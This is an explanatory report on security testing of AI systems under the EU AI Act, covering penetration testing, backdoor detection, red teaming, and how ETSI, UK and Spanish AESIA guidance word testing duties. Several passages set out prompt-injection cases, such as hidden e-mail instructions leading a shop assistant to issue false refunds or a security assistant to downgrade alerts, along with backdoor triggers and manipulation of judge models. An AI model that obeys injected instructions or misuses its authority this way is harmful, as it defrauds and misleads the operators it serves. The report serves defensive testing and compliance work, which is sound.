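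AESIA recommends both kinds of code analysis for AI systems. Static analysis can detect an outdated or compromised AI framework, the shared software developers use to build models. Dynamic analysis should focus on who can reach the model, who controls its inputs, and whether someone with limited permissions could gain wider ones. In AESIA's second running case, a biometric system that records attendance at work, the provider regularly scans its machine-learning libraries, runs dynamic analysis on the live system, and carries out penetration tests. The agency also suggests that contracts with outside developers require SAST and DAST and set deadlines for fixing critical flaws.

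Neither kind of analysis does much to assess the scoring model's judgment. The model's behaviour comes from millions of learned numbers, and static analysis of the surrounding code would give the same results whether those numbers were good, bad or tampered with.

An audit has a different purpose from all of these. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of leading AI companies in which outsiders with access to non-public information verify the companies' safety and security claims and evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards. An auditor of the grants provider might read a penetration test report and check that someone fixed the problems it lists. The auditor might also notice that former employees keep their accounts for months, which testers with two weeks and no former employee's password could easily miss. Scarfone and colleagues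 similarly note that tests are less likely than document reviews to find weaknesses in policy and configuration.

### Would an AI-oriented test find a back door?

The 2008 guide lists eight common categories of flaw that penetration testers exploit, such as insecure default settings and programs that fail to check their input. All eight are flaws in software or its configuration. AESIA's guide extends testing to the model by recommending AI-oriented penetration tests, in which testers attempt evasion, inversion and extraction. It also suggests toolkits, including IBM's open-source Adversarial Robustness Toolbox.

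These are sensible things to test, but AESIA lists them as a control against back doors in models, and they are poorly suited to that purpose. A model with a back door behaves normally until its input contains a trigger the attacker has chosen. The scoring model might score every application correctly except those with a particular combination of postcode, rent and filing date, which it always approves. An attacker could plant this behaviour by poisoning the training data or by altering the model directly.

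An evasion test looks for inputs that make the model err, so in principle it could find the trigger, but random guessing is unlikely to succeed. If each of the three fields in the example has 1,000 possible values, there are a billion combinations, and 10,000 random applications would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of including the right one. A tester with full access to the model can search far more effectively, especially by looking for a single pattern that changes the result for many different applicants. But standard evasion tests look for any small change to a given input that makes the model err. Models without back doors have such weaknesses too, so finding one doesn't show that anyone planted it.

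Inversion could help only if the back door came from poisoned records, which a tester might notice after reconstructing the training data. But AESIA describes full reconstruction as harder than the other inversion attacks, and the more common membership test would help only a tester who already suspected a particular record. A provider that trained its own model can inspect the data instead. If the attacker changed the model's parameters directly, there are no poisoned records to find.

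Extraction is the least useful of the three. The tester sends the model many inputs and trains a copy on its answers. If none of the inputs contains the trigger, the copy will learn the normal behaviour and probably not the back door.

AESIA recommends STRIP, a technique for detecting triggers, but places it under data poisoning. STRIP disturbs an input and measures how much the model's answers vary. Ordinary inputs tend to produce varying answers, while a strong trigger tends to keep producing the same one. In the attendance example, the provider uses STRIP during training to look for triggers in the data. STRIP needs an input that contains the trigger, so it is better for filtering suspicious data than for proving that a finished model is clean.

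The conventional part of a penetration test may do more against back doors than the three AI attacks. If testers manage to change the training data or overwrite the model file, they have shown how a back door could get in, and the provider can close that route. This does not help if a supplier's pre-trained model already contains a back door. A provider that ran all the tests in AESIA's entry on back doors and found nothing would learn something about evasion, privacy and copying, but very little about hidden triggers.

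### The proposal to count violated objectives

AESIA widens the set of attacks that testers try. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, July 2026) proposes changing what counts as a successful attack. It argues that an attacker can defeat an AI system's purpose without breaking into anything, and that testers should report this as a penetration.

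On their definition, a penetration has taken place when an attacker described in a stated threat model can realistically cause "AI-governed behavior that violates one or more operational objectives". Most of the work is in the component terms:

- An **operational objective** is an outcome or constraint that the system should preserve both in normal use and under attack. "The assistant should be trustworthy" is too vague to test. "The system must never approve a grant above €5,000 without a case handler's confirmation" would do.
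- **AI-governed behaviour** is anything the system does that a learned model materially shapes, including summaries, rankings, recommendations and actions taken through other software.
- An **adversarial influence path** is a sequence of steps by which the attacker in the threat model could realistically affect that behaviour. Changing the model's parameters is a valid path for someone who has broken into the model store, but not for an ordinary applicant.
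- A **violation** occurs when the behaviour causes, enables or materially contributes to the failure of an objective. The system may do the harmful thing itself or mislead a person into doing it.

The testers then define the objectives, identify the AI behaviour each one depends on, map the ways an attacker could influence that behaviour, decide what will count as failure, run the attack scenarios, and report the evidence. The rules of engagement must state whether testers may, for instance, submit hostile documents, alter material that the system retrieves or create fake cases, because permission to attack a list of servers would not cover these actions.

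Since a model may respond differently to the same input, Allahbakhsh and colleagues expect testers to repeat a scenario and report how often it succeeded, along with the model version, settings and other conditions. They distinguish five possible results:

- **confirmed penetration**, with the whole path from attacker to violated objective demonstrated
- **conditional penetration**, which works only under certain settings or permissions
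- **behavioural susceptibility**, where the attacker influences the system but no objective fails
- **non-security model failure**, where the system goes wrong but the testers find no feasible route for an attacker
- **no observed penetration** under the tested threat model

The main example is an assistant in a security operations centre, the office that monitors an organisation's computers for attacks. The assistant summarises alerts, recommends how serious each one is and can update tickets. The objective is that no serious incident is downgraded, closed or omitted without sufficient evidence and an analyst's confirmation. The attacker has no password and no direct access to the model, but can place text in a web page, log entry or e-mail header that the assistant will read. The testers first run a known serious alert without hostile text to check that the assistant escalates it. They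 then add the text and run the same alert repeatedly. The attack succeeds if, for example, the assistant recommends closing the incident or leaves key evidence out of its summary.

The example is hypothetical, so Allahbakhsh and colleagues have no success rates to report and no evidence that two test teams would classify the same result the same way. They offer a set of definitions, and the fairest way to judge them is to apply them to cases.

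### Three cases

In the first case, someone steals an engineer's key to the store that holds the scoring model. A conventional penetration tester who obtained the key and opened the store would have succeeded, because the login is a security feature and the tester got past it. (If the client had handed over the key to simulate a leak, opening the store would prove nothing, and the finding would be whatever the tester managed to do next.)

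The definition proposed by Allahbakhsh and colleagues does not cover every conventional penetration, although they describe conventional penetration as a special case of their wider concept. It covers a thief who replaces the scoring model with one that approves ineligible applicants. But if the thief only copies the file, the model behaves as before, so no AI-governed behaviour has violated an objective and, under the wording of the definition, there has been no penetration. They clearly don't intend this, since they insist throughout that the compromise of ordinary resources still counts. A simple fix is to treat the conventional and proposed definitions as alternatives, so that a tester succeeds either by getting past a security control or by inducing behaviour that violates an objective.

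The definition was designed for the second case. A shop's AI assistant reads customers' e-mails and can issue refunds. A fraudster sends an e-mail with hidden instructions, and the assistant refunds a purchase that never happened. Nobody has stolen a password, and the assistant has used only the powers the shop gave it. Security specialists call this a confused deputy: a program that an attacker tricks into misusing its legitimate authority.

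Under the proposal, this is a confirmed penetration if the shop had set an objective such as "no refund without a matching purchase" and the attack works reliably enough. If the attack works only when the shop has switched off a spending limit, the result is conditional. If an employee checks every refund and rejects this one, the assistant was susceptible but the attack did not violate the objective.

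The conventional answer is less clear. If the e-mail got around a rule that large refunds need human approval, the tester has circumvented a security feature, but without such a rule there was arguably nothing to circumvent. The broader definitions in NIST's glossary could still cover the case, and conventional testing has close parallels. Scarfone and colleagues include attacks in which a web form passes a user's text to a database, which runs it as a command. They also say penetration tests often include tricking staff, for example by phoning a help desk and asking for a password reset. If testers may deceive staff by telephone, there is no obvious reason to exclude manipulating an AI assistant by e-mail.

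The gap is partly due to habit. A good tester could already have reported the refund under the existing definitions, but a client who ordered a test of "the web server and the customer accounts" would probably never have heard about it. The new definition would make the refund harder to leave out, because testers would have to ask what the assistant is for before agreeing on the scope.

The third case involves no attack. An applicant uploads a genuine certificate, the language model misreads a blurred date, and the case handler rejects someone who was entitled to the money. Neither definition counts this as a penetration. In the proposal's terms, it is a non-security model failure, which belongs to quality control. The applicant may be harmed just as badly as by an attack, and the provider may still have breached the AI Act's separate requirements for accuracy and robustness.

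An ordinary error can become a way to attack the system even if the model doesn't change. Suppose the model regularly reads blurred dates as recent ones, and applicants with expired certificates learn to blur the dates on purpose. A tester who finds a harmless-looking mistake therefore has to ask whether someone could cause it at will and gain from it.

### Security failure or poor performance?

The main objection to the wider definition rests on this unstable boundary. A conventional finding is usually easy to check, because the testers either read the protected file or did not. Objectives such as "accurate triage" or "correct decisions" are much looser. AI systems make mistakes all the time, and a tester who tries enough strange inputs will find some. If each mistake counts as a "penetration", security teams can no longer use the word to identify what to fix, and testers could report a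 model's ordinary weaknesses as a breach. A provider could also dismiss a real attack as one more error.

Allahbakhsh and colleagues say that a misclassification or harmful output is not by itself a penetration, and that "the model was fooled" is not an adequate finding. The report has to identify an attacker with realistic abilities, the path the attacker used, the resulting behaviour and the objective that failed. The testers must also set the criteria for failure before they start, so that they can't call whatever they find a violation. Article 9 of the AI Act sets a similar requirement for providers' own tests.

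This reply works well for mistakes that have nothing to do with an attacker, but less well when the system makes the same mistake with and without one. Suppose the shop's assistant wrongly approves 3 of 100 ordinary false claims and 9 of 100 that contain hidden instructions. Some of the nine would have been approved anyway, so the attack success rate overstates the effect of the instructions. Chance alone could plausibly explain the difference with 100 trials of each kind, but almost certainly not with 1,000 of each at the same rates. The baseline run in the security-centre example is therefore essential, and a system that already makes occasional errors needs more than one clean run.

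Showing that a difference is reliable does not settle how large it must be to count as a successful attack. Allahbakhsh and colleagues treat this as an open research problem and offer no threshold. They suggest that a low success rate may be serious if the system has great authority, while a high one may matter little if later checks catch the errors. They also acknowledge that objectives depend on context and partly on values. The phrase "materially contributes" is also open to dispute, since it may be unclear whether a slightly misleading summary contributed to a case handler's bad decision.

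The result of a test also depends on who writes the objectives. If the grants provider chose "no payment without a case handler's approval", an applicant who corrupted the summary could deceive the handler into approving the payment, and the system would still pass. If the objective were to pay only eligible applicants, the same attack would count as successful. Conventional tests have a similar weakness, because a client can exclude its most fragile server from the scope. However, an outsider can spot an excluded server more easily than a badly chosen objective.

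On balance, the wider definition is worth adding to the conventional one, provided the report states the objectives and baseline results. It also fits the law better, because Article 15(5) of the AI Act does not limit the attacks it covers to break-ins. A provider whose penetration testers tried only to steal files and gain access to administrator accounts would have evidence about only part of that requirement, and would still need to test how the model behaves when people try to mislead it.

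## Adversarial testing and red teaming

Adversarial testing, in which testers try to make an AI model or system fail, covers three rather different activities.

| Activity | Example in the grants system | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring accuracy under evasion | Testers alter applications and count how many the scoring model now gets wrong. | A percentage |
| Probing a language model or agent | Testers try to make the language model write false summaries, reveal private data or produce abusive text. | A list of failures, often with a success rate |
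| Red-teaming an organisation | Testers try to copy the scoring model by any permitted route, including deceiving the provider's staff. | An account of how far they got and whether anyone noticed |

"Red teaming" can refer to either of the last two rows. A red team is a group that plays the attacker, and the term came to AI from conventional security. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) describes conventional red teaming as a way to find gaps in an organisation's processes, policies and staff behaviour as well as in its technology. It overlaps with penetration testing and differs mostly in emphasis. Penetration testers usually look for ways into a listed set of systems, while a red team is more likely to start from a goal, such as stealing the model, and to keep the exercise secret from the defenders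 to see whether they react.

### Security or harmful content

Measuring a model's accuracy under evasion attacks and red-teaming an organisation both concern cybersecurity, because the attacker is working against the system's operator. Probing a language model may concern cybersecurity, harmful content (such as abuse) or dangerous capabilities (such as help with making weapons), and test reports often mix these three.

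*On the security and privacy of LLMs in Mobility* (Conti, Perinello and Salviati, 2026) distinguishes jailbreaking from prompt injection. Jailbreaking gets a model to produce content that its developer prohibited, while prompt injection overrides the constraints of the system in which the model works. Asking who is harmed often helps to tell them apart. If a user persuades a chatbot to explain how to make a poison, the possible victims are other people, and the chatbot's owner may have lost no data or money. If hidden instructions in an applicant's letter change the summary that a case handler reads, the victim is the office that runs the system.

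Security testing and testing for harmful content sometimes overlap. A jailbreak that makes the grants system's language model disclose another applicant's income is also a security failure. But some tests for harmful content involve no attacker, such as checking whether a model answers an innocent question with a racist remark. Those results are useful, but they don't show how well the model resists attack. A model supplier could truthfully report thousands of adversarial tests without having tested how the model handles a hostile document.

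### How official documents use the words

ETSI's baseline standard defines "adversarial attack", but its list of terms has no entry for adversarial testing, red teaming or penetration testing, so readers have to infer what such testing covers from the definition of the attack. That definition includes inputs that cause "unintended outcomes", which is broad enough to cover a jailbreak, although the standard as a whole is about security. According to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *ETSI publishes technical report on testing AI and ML systems*, a separate ETSI report gives metrics for correctness, robustness, freedom from bias and security. That report therefore distinguishes robustness from security, as does Article 15 of the AI Act.

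The NIST taxonomy defines adversarial machine learning as the study of attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning. For predictive models such as the scoring model, Vassilev and colleagues group attacks by whether they damage the system's availability, its integrity or people's privacy, and add a group for supply chain attacks. For generative models they also add "misuse violations", which puts jailbreaks for harmful content in the same taxonomy as evasion. They leave out inaccuracy and other failures that arise without an attacker. Adversarial testing in the everyday sense also covers these failures. For example, a tester might try to make the language model fail by giving it the blurriest honest certificates in the archive.

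Article 55 of the AI Act ties adversarial testing to systemic risks, so there it largely means testing for dangerous capabilities. Article 15 uses "adversarial" only in the phrase "adversarial examples". The draft standard prEN 18282 lists tests for poisoning and confidentiality separately, which suggests that its committee uses "adversarial testing" mainly for evasion. AESIA uses "adversarial" much more broadly, for any attack on an AI system.

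The same test can therefore count as adversarial testing under one document but not another, so a buyer who wants adversarial testing would do better to list the attacks in the contract than to rely on the term.

### Accuracy under attack and attack success rate

Suppose the scoring model gets 950 of 1,000 test applications right, an ordinary accuracy of 95%. Testers then try to alter each of those 950 so that the model gets it wrong, and they succeed with 190. The model still gets 760 of the 1,000 right, so its accuracy under attack is 76%. The attack success rate is 190 out of 950, or 20%.

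The two figures have different denominators because of the 50 applications that the model got wrong from the start. An attacker has nothing to do there, so they don't count towards the attack success rate, but they remain errors and lower the accuracy. If they stay wrong, the figures are linked:

accuracy under attack = ordinary accuracy × (1 − attack success rate) = 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76

Either figure can mislead if it appears alone. If a second model gets only 800 applications right, and testers cause it to get 80 of those wrong, its attack success rate is 10%, half that of the first model, but its accuracy under attack is only 72%. A provider could advertise the lower attack success rate even though the second model makes more mistakes than the first, both with and without an attacker.

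The figures also depend on what the attacker wants. Suppose 300 of the 950 applications came from ineligible people, and the testers got 40 of those approved. The other 150 successes were eligible applications that the model now rejects. For fraud, the relevant success rate is 40 out of 300, about 13%. The 150 wrongful rejections would matter more for sabotage.

AESIA describes an attack that would not show up in either figure, or in any test that counts only wrong answers. The attacker leaves the model's answer correct but lowers its confidence, in order to influence the person who supervises the system. In the grants system, many correct scores with low confidence might lead case handlers to ignore the confidence warning.

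How testers choose their alterations also matters. In its guide to robustness, AESIA (2025) recommends disturbing a system's inputs to see how it copes with less controlled conditions, such as by changing the brightness of an image or simulating drops of liquid on a lens. For a system that detects false police reports, the agency's example provider makes small changes to the wording of reports and checks that the classification stays stable. Testers who choose such changes at random measure how the model copes with typical disturbances, whereas an attacker looks for the worst one. A model could handle 999 of 1,000 random changes to a certificate and still fail when an applicant finds the remaining one.

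AESIA also describes formal methods, mathematical techniques that can prove whether an adversarial example exists within a defined range of inputs. A successful proof covers every input in the range, including those no tester thought of. But formal methods usually need more computing power than other tests, and their proofs don't apply outside the defined range. A proof about slight changes in brightness, for example, would not cover a forged signature.

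### The attacker's access and budget

A model's accuracy under attack depends on assumptions about the attacker, including what they can see, how many tries they get and how much of the input they may change. The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate how much results for the same scoring model could differ.

| Assumed attacker | Successes out of 950 | Attack success rate | Accuracy under attack |
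|---|---|---|---|
| An applicant with no inside knowledge and one try | 19 | 2% | 93.1% |
| An outsider who can send 1,000 queries per application to an online eligibility checker | 190 | 20% | 76% |
| A tester with the model file and no limit on queries | 855 | 90% | 9.5% |

All three rows could be honest results. The first is relevant if applicants can apply only once a year and never see a score, and the last is relevant if someone steals the model. An attacker with the model file can do everything the outsider can, so that attacker's best success rate should be at least as high as the outsider's. If a report shows a lower rate, the testers probably used a poor attack.

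The success rate can also change with what counts as an attempt. In the second row, an attempt is the whole effort against one application. If the testers had counted every query, they would have had up to 950,000 attempts and a success rate of about 0.02%. Repeated tries matter particularly for language models, whose answers vary. If a hostile document works 5% of the time and the tries are independent, an attacker who can submit it 20 times has a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰). A report that gives only the 5% figure would make the system look much safer than it is against an attacker who keeps trying.

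### Manual, automated and mixed red teaming

Red teams that probe language models can write their own attacks, have software generate them, or do both. Srivastava and colleagues reviewed research on these approaches by searching five databases for open-access computer science publications in English from 2022 to 2025. They considered the top 500 to 1,000 records from each database, 4,340 in all. They did not search the preprint server where much AI research first appears, because its papers are not peer-reviewed, but many of the studies they discuss are preprints.

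The review is more useful for its overview of the field than for its figures. It reports that publications on automated red teaming rose from 376 in 2022 to 2,043 in 2024, then fell to 1,352 in 2025. However, the search terms included "automated" and "algorithmic" as alternatives, so a paper could match without having anything to do with attacks. The review doesn't combine the studies into an estimate of how many weaknesses each approach finds. It was written in the Responsible AI Office of Infosys, an IT services company, and favours automation.

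Manual red teaming needs skilled people and a lot of preparation. Srivastava and colleagues consider it slow, expensive and hard to repeat often, and note that different people may test inconsistently and overlook whole types of attack. Its advantage is that testers can use their judgment. For example, someone who understands how a benefits office works might notice that a letter made to look like it came from the tax authority would carry special weight in a summary. A general list of hostile prompts would probably not include such a letter.

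Automated red teaming typically uses three models. An attack model generates hostile inputs, the target model responds, and a judge model assesses whether the attack worked. The attack model can then use the responses to improve its next attempt. This allows far more testing than people could do by hand. JailBench, a Chinese-language test set, contains 10,800 attack prompts, expanded by software from 540 harmful requests. Across 13 language models, these prompts succeeded more often than those in earlier Chinese test sets. S-Eval has more than 220,000 prompts covering 102 kinds of risk.

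A large set of test prompts can still have narrow coverage. Models and their safeguards learn mostly from English text, and automated attackers have the same bias, so generating more prompts won't necessarily fill the gaps in other languages. Many test sets also consist of single prompts, while real attackers can continue the conversation. Srivastava and colleagues cite work in which attacks spread over a conversation succeeded markedly more often. They also advise that older models often make better attackers, because newer ones tend to refuse to write harmful prompts. However, an older model may be much less inventive than the attackers the system will face.

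The judge may be the weakest part. In experiments by Eiras and colleagues that the review describes, modest changes in the style of the answers raised the share of harmful answers a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. In extreme cases, manipulated answers led a judge to classify every harmful one as safe. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 attacks succeed, and that a judge misses 10% of the successes and wrongly flags 2% of the failures. It counts 196 successes. If the target model then writes in a different style and the judge misses 34% of the successes, it counts 148. The measured attack success rate falls from about 20% to 15%, even though the same number of attacks succeeded.

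Srivastava and colleagues recommend automating most of the testing and having human experts handle the most complex or novel attacks. They cite a team that red-teamed 100 generative AI products and similarly concluded that automation increases coverage but human oversight remains indispensable. Given the problems with judges, people should also check a sample of the automated verdicts, including some of the answers marked safe.

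The review is a little too pessimistic about repeatability. It warns that an attack success rate applies only to one session and may not be reproducible in an audit, and it argues that repeatability is contrary to how generative models work. Single answers do vary, but an average over many attempts can be quite stable. If the true rate is 20%, a run of 100 independent attempts will usually give a result between 12% and 28%, and a run of 2,500 will usually give one between about 18% and 22%. An auditor can reasonably expect a similar result from another run of 2,500 if the model version, settings, prompts and judge all stay the same. Online suppliers sometimes update their models, so a provider needs to record the version it tested.

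Comparing systems is harder. Srivastava and colleagues give the example of a bank's chatbot, for which an attack success rate means little unless the prompts concern banking. They suggest reporting separate rates for prompts that fit the application and prompts that don't. A low rate on general requests for harmful content would not show that the chatbot protects account details.

Much current red teaming has this weakness. The review summarises a 2025 report from the Software Engineering Institute, a US research centre, which compared red teaming of generative AI with red teaming in cybersecurity. The researchers found that most AI efforts concentrate on jailbreaks and similar prompt-based attacks, with little threat modelling and inconsistent metrics. Cybersecurity teams more often imitate a particular kind of attacker through several stages of an attack and report their findings in a structured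 way. Research on AI applications may omit security testing altogether. Conti and colleagues examined 35 studies that used language models and related AI for transport tasks such as managing traffic, and found that only one included even a partial assessment of vulnerabilities. These were research projects and not necessarily products in use, but 25 used the AI to make or guide decisions or to predict traffic and movement.

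### Testing every change

AESIA recommends that a blue team develop the model and a red team attack it with white-box, grey-box and black-box methods. (In conventional security, the blue team usually defends an organisation's systems.) In the agency's grants example, the red team builds automated tests that repeat attacks on known weaknesses, and runs them every time the blue team changes the model. It also has to add tests as new weaknesses become known.

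Every version needs testing because a change can improve ordinary accuracy while weakening security. Suppose the blue team retrains the scoring model and its accuracy rises from 95% to 96%, while the attack success rate rises from 20% to 30%. Accuracy under attack then falls from 76% to about 67%, which the blue team would miss without the red team's tests.

Automated tests of this kind are good at catching old weaknesses that return, but they are less likely to find new ones, so the red team still needs time to explore. The blue team may also learn, even unintentionally, to build models that pass the familiar tests. Srivastava and colleagues warn of systems that "pass the test but fail the goal". A provider could limit this by keeping some of the red team's attacks secret from the developers.

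Changes outside the model can matter as much as changes to it. A new document reader might pass the language model hidden text that the old reader discarded, even though the scoring model hasn't changed. In AESIA's attendance example, automated vulnerability scans run on every new release of the system and whenever the provider adds training data. It would make sense to run the red team's tests on the same occasions.

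A small provider may struggle to keep the teams separate. AESIA describes the company in the grants example as a start-up where some staff have several roles, so the same engineer could easily build a defence and then attack it. That is better than no attack, but the engineer is likely to miss the same weaknesses they missed when designing the defence.

### When one exercise is both kinds of test

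Adversarial testing and penetration testing are easiest to tell apart when the model only produces a score. The difference is less clear for an agent with access to company tools, such as one that reads incoming e-mail, searches internal files and prepares payments.

In adversarial testing, testers might put the agent in a copy of the system with simulated tools, send it 100 hostile emails and count how often it prepares a forbidden payment. In penetration testing, they might instead use an ordinary employee's account, without involving the agent, and discover that a misconfiguration gives that account access to the payroll files.

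Suppose a hostile e-mail leads the agent to find a file containing a password and send it to the testers, who use the password to log in to the payments server. The exercise is both an adversarial test and a penetration test. Two separate teams might have missed how serious the problem was, because one would have reported that the agent sometimes discloses files and the other that someone had stored a password carelessly. Srivastava and colleagues suggest planning such exercises with two catalogues from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation: ATLAS for attacks on AI and ATT&CK for the conventional steps around them.

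Agents also need longer tests than chatbots. An agent with memory may store hostile text from one e-mail and act on it days later, in a session that looks harmless. Testers who reset the agent after every message would miss this, so Srivastava and colleagues call for tests that follow the agent's behaviour throughout its work.

A company that has promised a customer both kinds of test could use one exercise for both, but it would need two kinds of evidence. The testers can show that a route to the payments server exists by completing it once, but they need many runs, including some with harmless e-mails for comparison, to estimate how reliably the e-mail deceives the agent. They would also have to look for conventional weaknesses unrelated to the agent.

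The attack success rate also depends on the stated goal. Suppose the agent attempts the forbidden payment in 30 of 100 runs, and a spending limit in the payments system blocks all 30. The attack success rate is 30% if the goal was to make the agent attempt the payment, and 0% if it was to move money. The company needs to know both figures because only the spending limit prevents a loss, and someone in the finance department may later raise it.

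## How strongly official guidance asks for each test

Nearly all official guidance on AI security tells developers to test a system before releasing it. Fewer documents name penetration testing or adversarial testing, and most of those that do are not legally binding. How strongly a document asks for a test depends on the verb it uses and on its legal force.

### "Shall", "should" and "may"

In technical standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) uses the same verbs and defines them in a table, where "shall" indicates "a requirement for the voluntary Code". These requirements do not bind companies that have not adopted the code.

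Suppose the company behind the grants system releases it without any security test. If the company never adopted ETSI's baseline standard, it has not breached that standard. If it advertises conformity, the advertisement is false. If the regional government wrote the standard into the purchase contract, the company has broken the contract. If the company had skipped only a step that the standard says it "should" take, it could still claim conformity, although a buyer can make any such step mandatory by writing it into the contract.

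The AI Act uses "shall" in its articles, which authorities can enforce, and "should" in its recitals, which help to interpret the articles but create no duties of their own.

Advice can also be worded very firmly. AESIA's cybersecurity guide says providers and deployers "must" apply its measures, but its first page says the guide is not binding. A provider that ignored the guide and protected its system another way would not break the law by doing so. ETSI's drafting rules, by contrast, forbid the word "must" except in quotations, but "shall" in an ETSI document can become enforceable through a contract.

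### How the test names disappeared

ETSI's standard developed from two earlier documents, and the wording changed along the way. The first is *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in 2023 with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from countries including Germany, Japan and Singapore. The guidelines describe a good provider as one that releases a system only after "appropriate and effective security evaluation such as benchmarking and red teaming". This is advice, and red teaming is only an example, but the sentence gives some idea of how demanding the evaluation should be.

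The UK government turned the guidelines into a voluntary code in January 2025, after a consultation in which 80% of respondents endorsed the plan. Under the code, developers "shall" ensure that what they release has been tested as part of a security assessment. Unlike the guidelines, the code does not mention red teaming or benchmarking. It also drops the words "appropriate and effective" from the sentence on testing, although "appropriate" remains in the heading above it.

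ETSI copied the code's testing clauses almost word for word, first into a technical specification in April 2025 and then into a European Standard, EN 304 223, in December 2025. Since the 2023 advice, the verb has strengthened to "shall", but the description of the test has become vaguer, probably because the drafters wanted requirements that would suit every kind of AI system, from a fraud detector to a chatbot. A developer can therefore meet the wording with much less work than the 2023 advice called for.

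The wording on updates also narrowed. The NCSC guidelines warn that changes to data, models or prompts can change how a system behaves, and they suggest treating major updates like new versions. The later documents repeat the advice but leave out that warning. In the grants system, rewriting the language model's standing instructions might take ten minutes and look like a minor change, yet it could undo the protection against hostile letters.

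### What the ETSI standard requires

Principle 9 of the standard covers testing, and a provision under Principle 11 covers major updates. Neither uses the terms "penetration testing" or "adversarial testing", which appear instead in ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (May 2025), a technical report (TR 104 128) that gives examples of how to meet each provision. The guide refers to the earlier technical specification, but that document's testing provisions are nearly identical to the standard's.

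| Provision in the standard | Verb | Examples in the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Developers ensure that everything they release has been through security testing. | shall | Periodic penetration testing of the system, red teaming of the model |
| System Operators test before deployment, with the developer's support. | shall | Benchmarks for function, performance and security |
| Developers share their findings with System Operators. | should | A standard process for passing on reports |
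| Developers check that outputs don't let users reverse-engineer the model or its training data. | should | Adversarial testing, expert review of outputs |
| Developers treat a major update as a new version and test it again. | should | Penetration testing and model red teaming |

The guide therefore lists penetration testing as a way to meet a requirement, but uses the term "adversarial testing" under a recommendation. This difference matters little, because the guide's examples for the requirement also include attacks on models. For instance, a bank's fraud detector should face evasion attacks during its penetration test. For a chatbot that reads uploaded documents, the guide suggests expanding the annual penetration test to cover hidden instructions in PDF files. Of all the examples in these documents, the chatbot is the closest to the grants system's language model, and it supports the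 idea that one exercise can combine both kinds of test.

These examples are not binding. The guide's list of verbs omits "shall", which appears only where the guide quotes the specification, and a disclaimer warns that the guide may not be accurate, sufficient or in line with any law. A developer could read the standard alone, run a vulnerability scan on its web server and argue that this was testing "as part of a security assessment process". The argument is weak, since the standard also requires developers to analyse threats and to design systems that withstand attacks on AI. But only the guide says that the tests must cover the threats in that analysis.

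The "should" on sharing findings leaves a similar gap. If the company's red team gets 20% of altered applications past the scoring model, the company may keep the report to itself and still conform. A different provision says that developers "shall" tell System Operators about threats they cannot resolve. If the company can't fix the problem, it must therefore tell the regional government about the threat, but not necessarily how often the attack worked. If the company thinks it has fixed the problem, the government may hear nothing and would have to find any remaining weakness in its own test before deployment.

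In the guide's example of a finding worth sharing, a fraud detection supplier tells its customers that the model is worse at rejecting evasion attacks when a payment goes to a vendor the account holder has used before. This is much more useful to a bank than a certificate that the model had passed, because the bank can add a manual check for such payments.

Whoever builds on someone else's model has the strictest duty to retest. A supplier that releases a major new version of its language model "should" test it again. Under a separate provision, developers and System Operators "shall" re-run evaluations on released models that they intend to use. The grants company would therefore have to evaluate the new version itself before switching, even if the supplier already had. The standard does not require this to be a security evaluation or define a "major" update.

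Under a third duty, the company "shall" analyse the threats again whenever it adds or changes a configuration option, at any stage of the system's life. This duty does not itself require another test, though the new analysis may well show that one is necessary.

The amount of retesting in the guide's examples also depends on the change. The guide's headline for major updates calls for both penetration testing and red teaming, but its example of a company putting a new language model behind an existing chatbot calls only for automated tests of whether the safeguards still work. A fraud model gets adversarial tests after major retraining, and a large model platform gets both kinds of test when a new version adds ways for outside software to connect. This makes sense because new connections create new ways to break in, while retraining mostly changes the model's decisions.

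ETSI set 30 September 2026 as the date by which national bodies had to publish or endorse its standard and withdraw any conflicting standards. That makes it the common European text on the subject, but not a legal requirement. Estonia's standards catalogue lists it as valid from 31 December 2025, with "None" under related directives or regulations. A January 2026 statement on Wired-Gov said that the UK would soon update its code to match the standard, and that ETSI was still developing a companion document on assessing conformity (TS 104 216). Until assessors have an agreed method, they could disagree about whether a given test satisfies Principle 9.

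### Spain's guide

AESIA's cybersecurity guide names many more tests than the ETSI standard. It is the eleventh of 16 guides listed in AESIA's *Practical guides for compliance with the Artificial Intelligence Act*. The guide came out of Spain's regulatory sandbox, a programme in which companies and the authorities work together on AI systems before the rules apply. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública (2025) announced the guides on 11 December 2025.

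Its testing advice is spread over several tables of weaknesses and remedies. The agency calls for periodic AI-oriented penetration tests, a red team, and regular audits that include simulated adversarial attacks to find undocumented defects. It also wants providers to automate security tests from the start of development, so that the attacks develop alongside the system.

The guide doesn't define "periodic", but it tells the provider to set a minimum frequency for security audits. In the example about attendance at work, the company chooses a quarterly internal review and a yearly external audit. AESIA goes further than ETSI on retesting, because every update, not only a major one, must receive all the applicable measures in the guide. Taken literally, that would mean a new penetration test after each small correction, which few start-ups could afford. The automated tests in the grants example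 are a more realistic way to follow this advice between full tests.

The provider has to do nearly all of this work. A deployer mainly has to read the manual, train its staff and apply the protections the manual assigns to it. The regional government has to do more under ETSI's standard, which requires a System Operator to do its own testing before deployment.

AESIA describes its guides as a stopgap until harmonised standards arrive. According to the EU's 2026 amendments, the delay in those standards is responsible for part of an unexpectedly heavy burden on companies (Diario Oficial de la Unión Europea, 2026). AESIA also says that a Commission working group will use its guides as a basis for European ones, so Spanish advice could influence what authorities elsewhere expect.

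AESIA promised to revise the guides once the EU had adopted the amendments. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the EU signed the amendments on 8 July 2026 and that they entered into force on 27 July, so a revision is now due. The edition described here is dated 10 December 2025, and anyone who relies on the guide should check for a later one. The dates in the guides need updating, but the advice on tests has less reason to change because the amendments did not change the list of attacks in Article 15.

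### The code for general-purpose models

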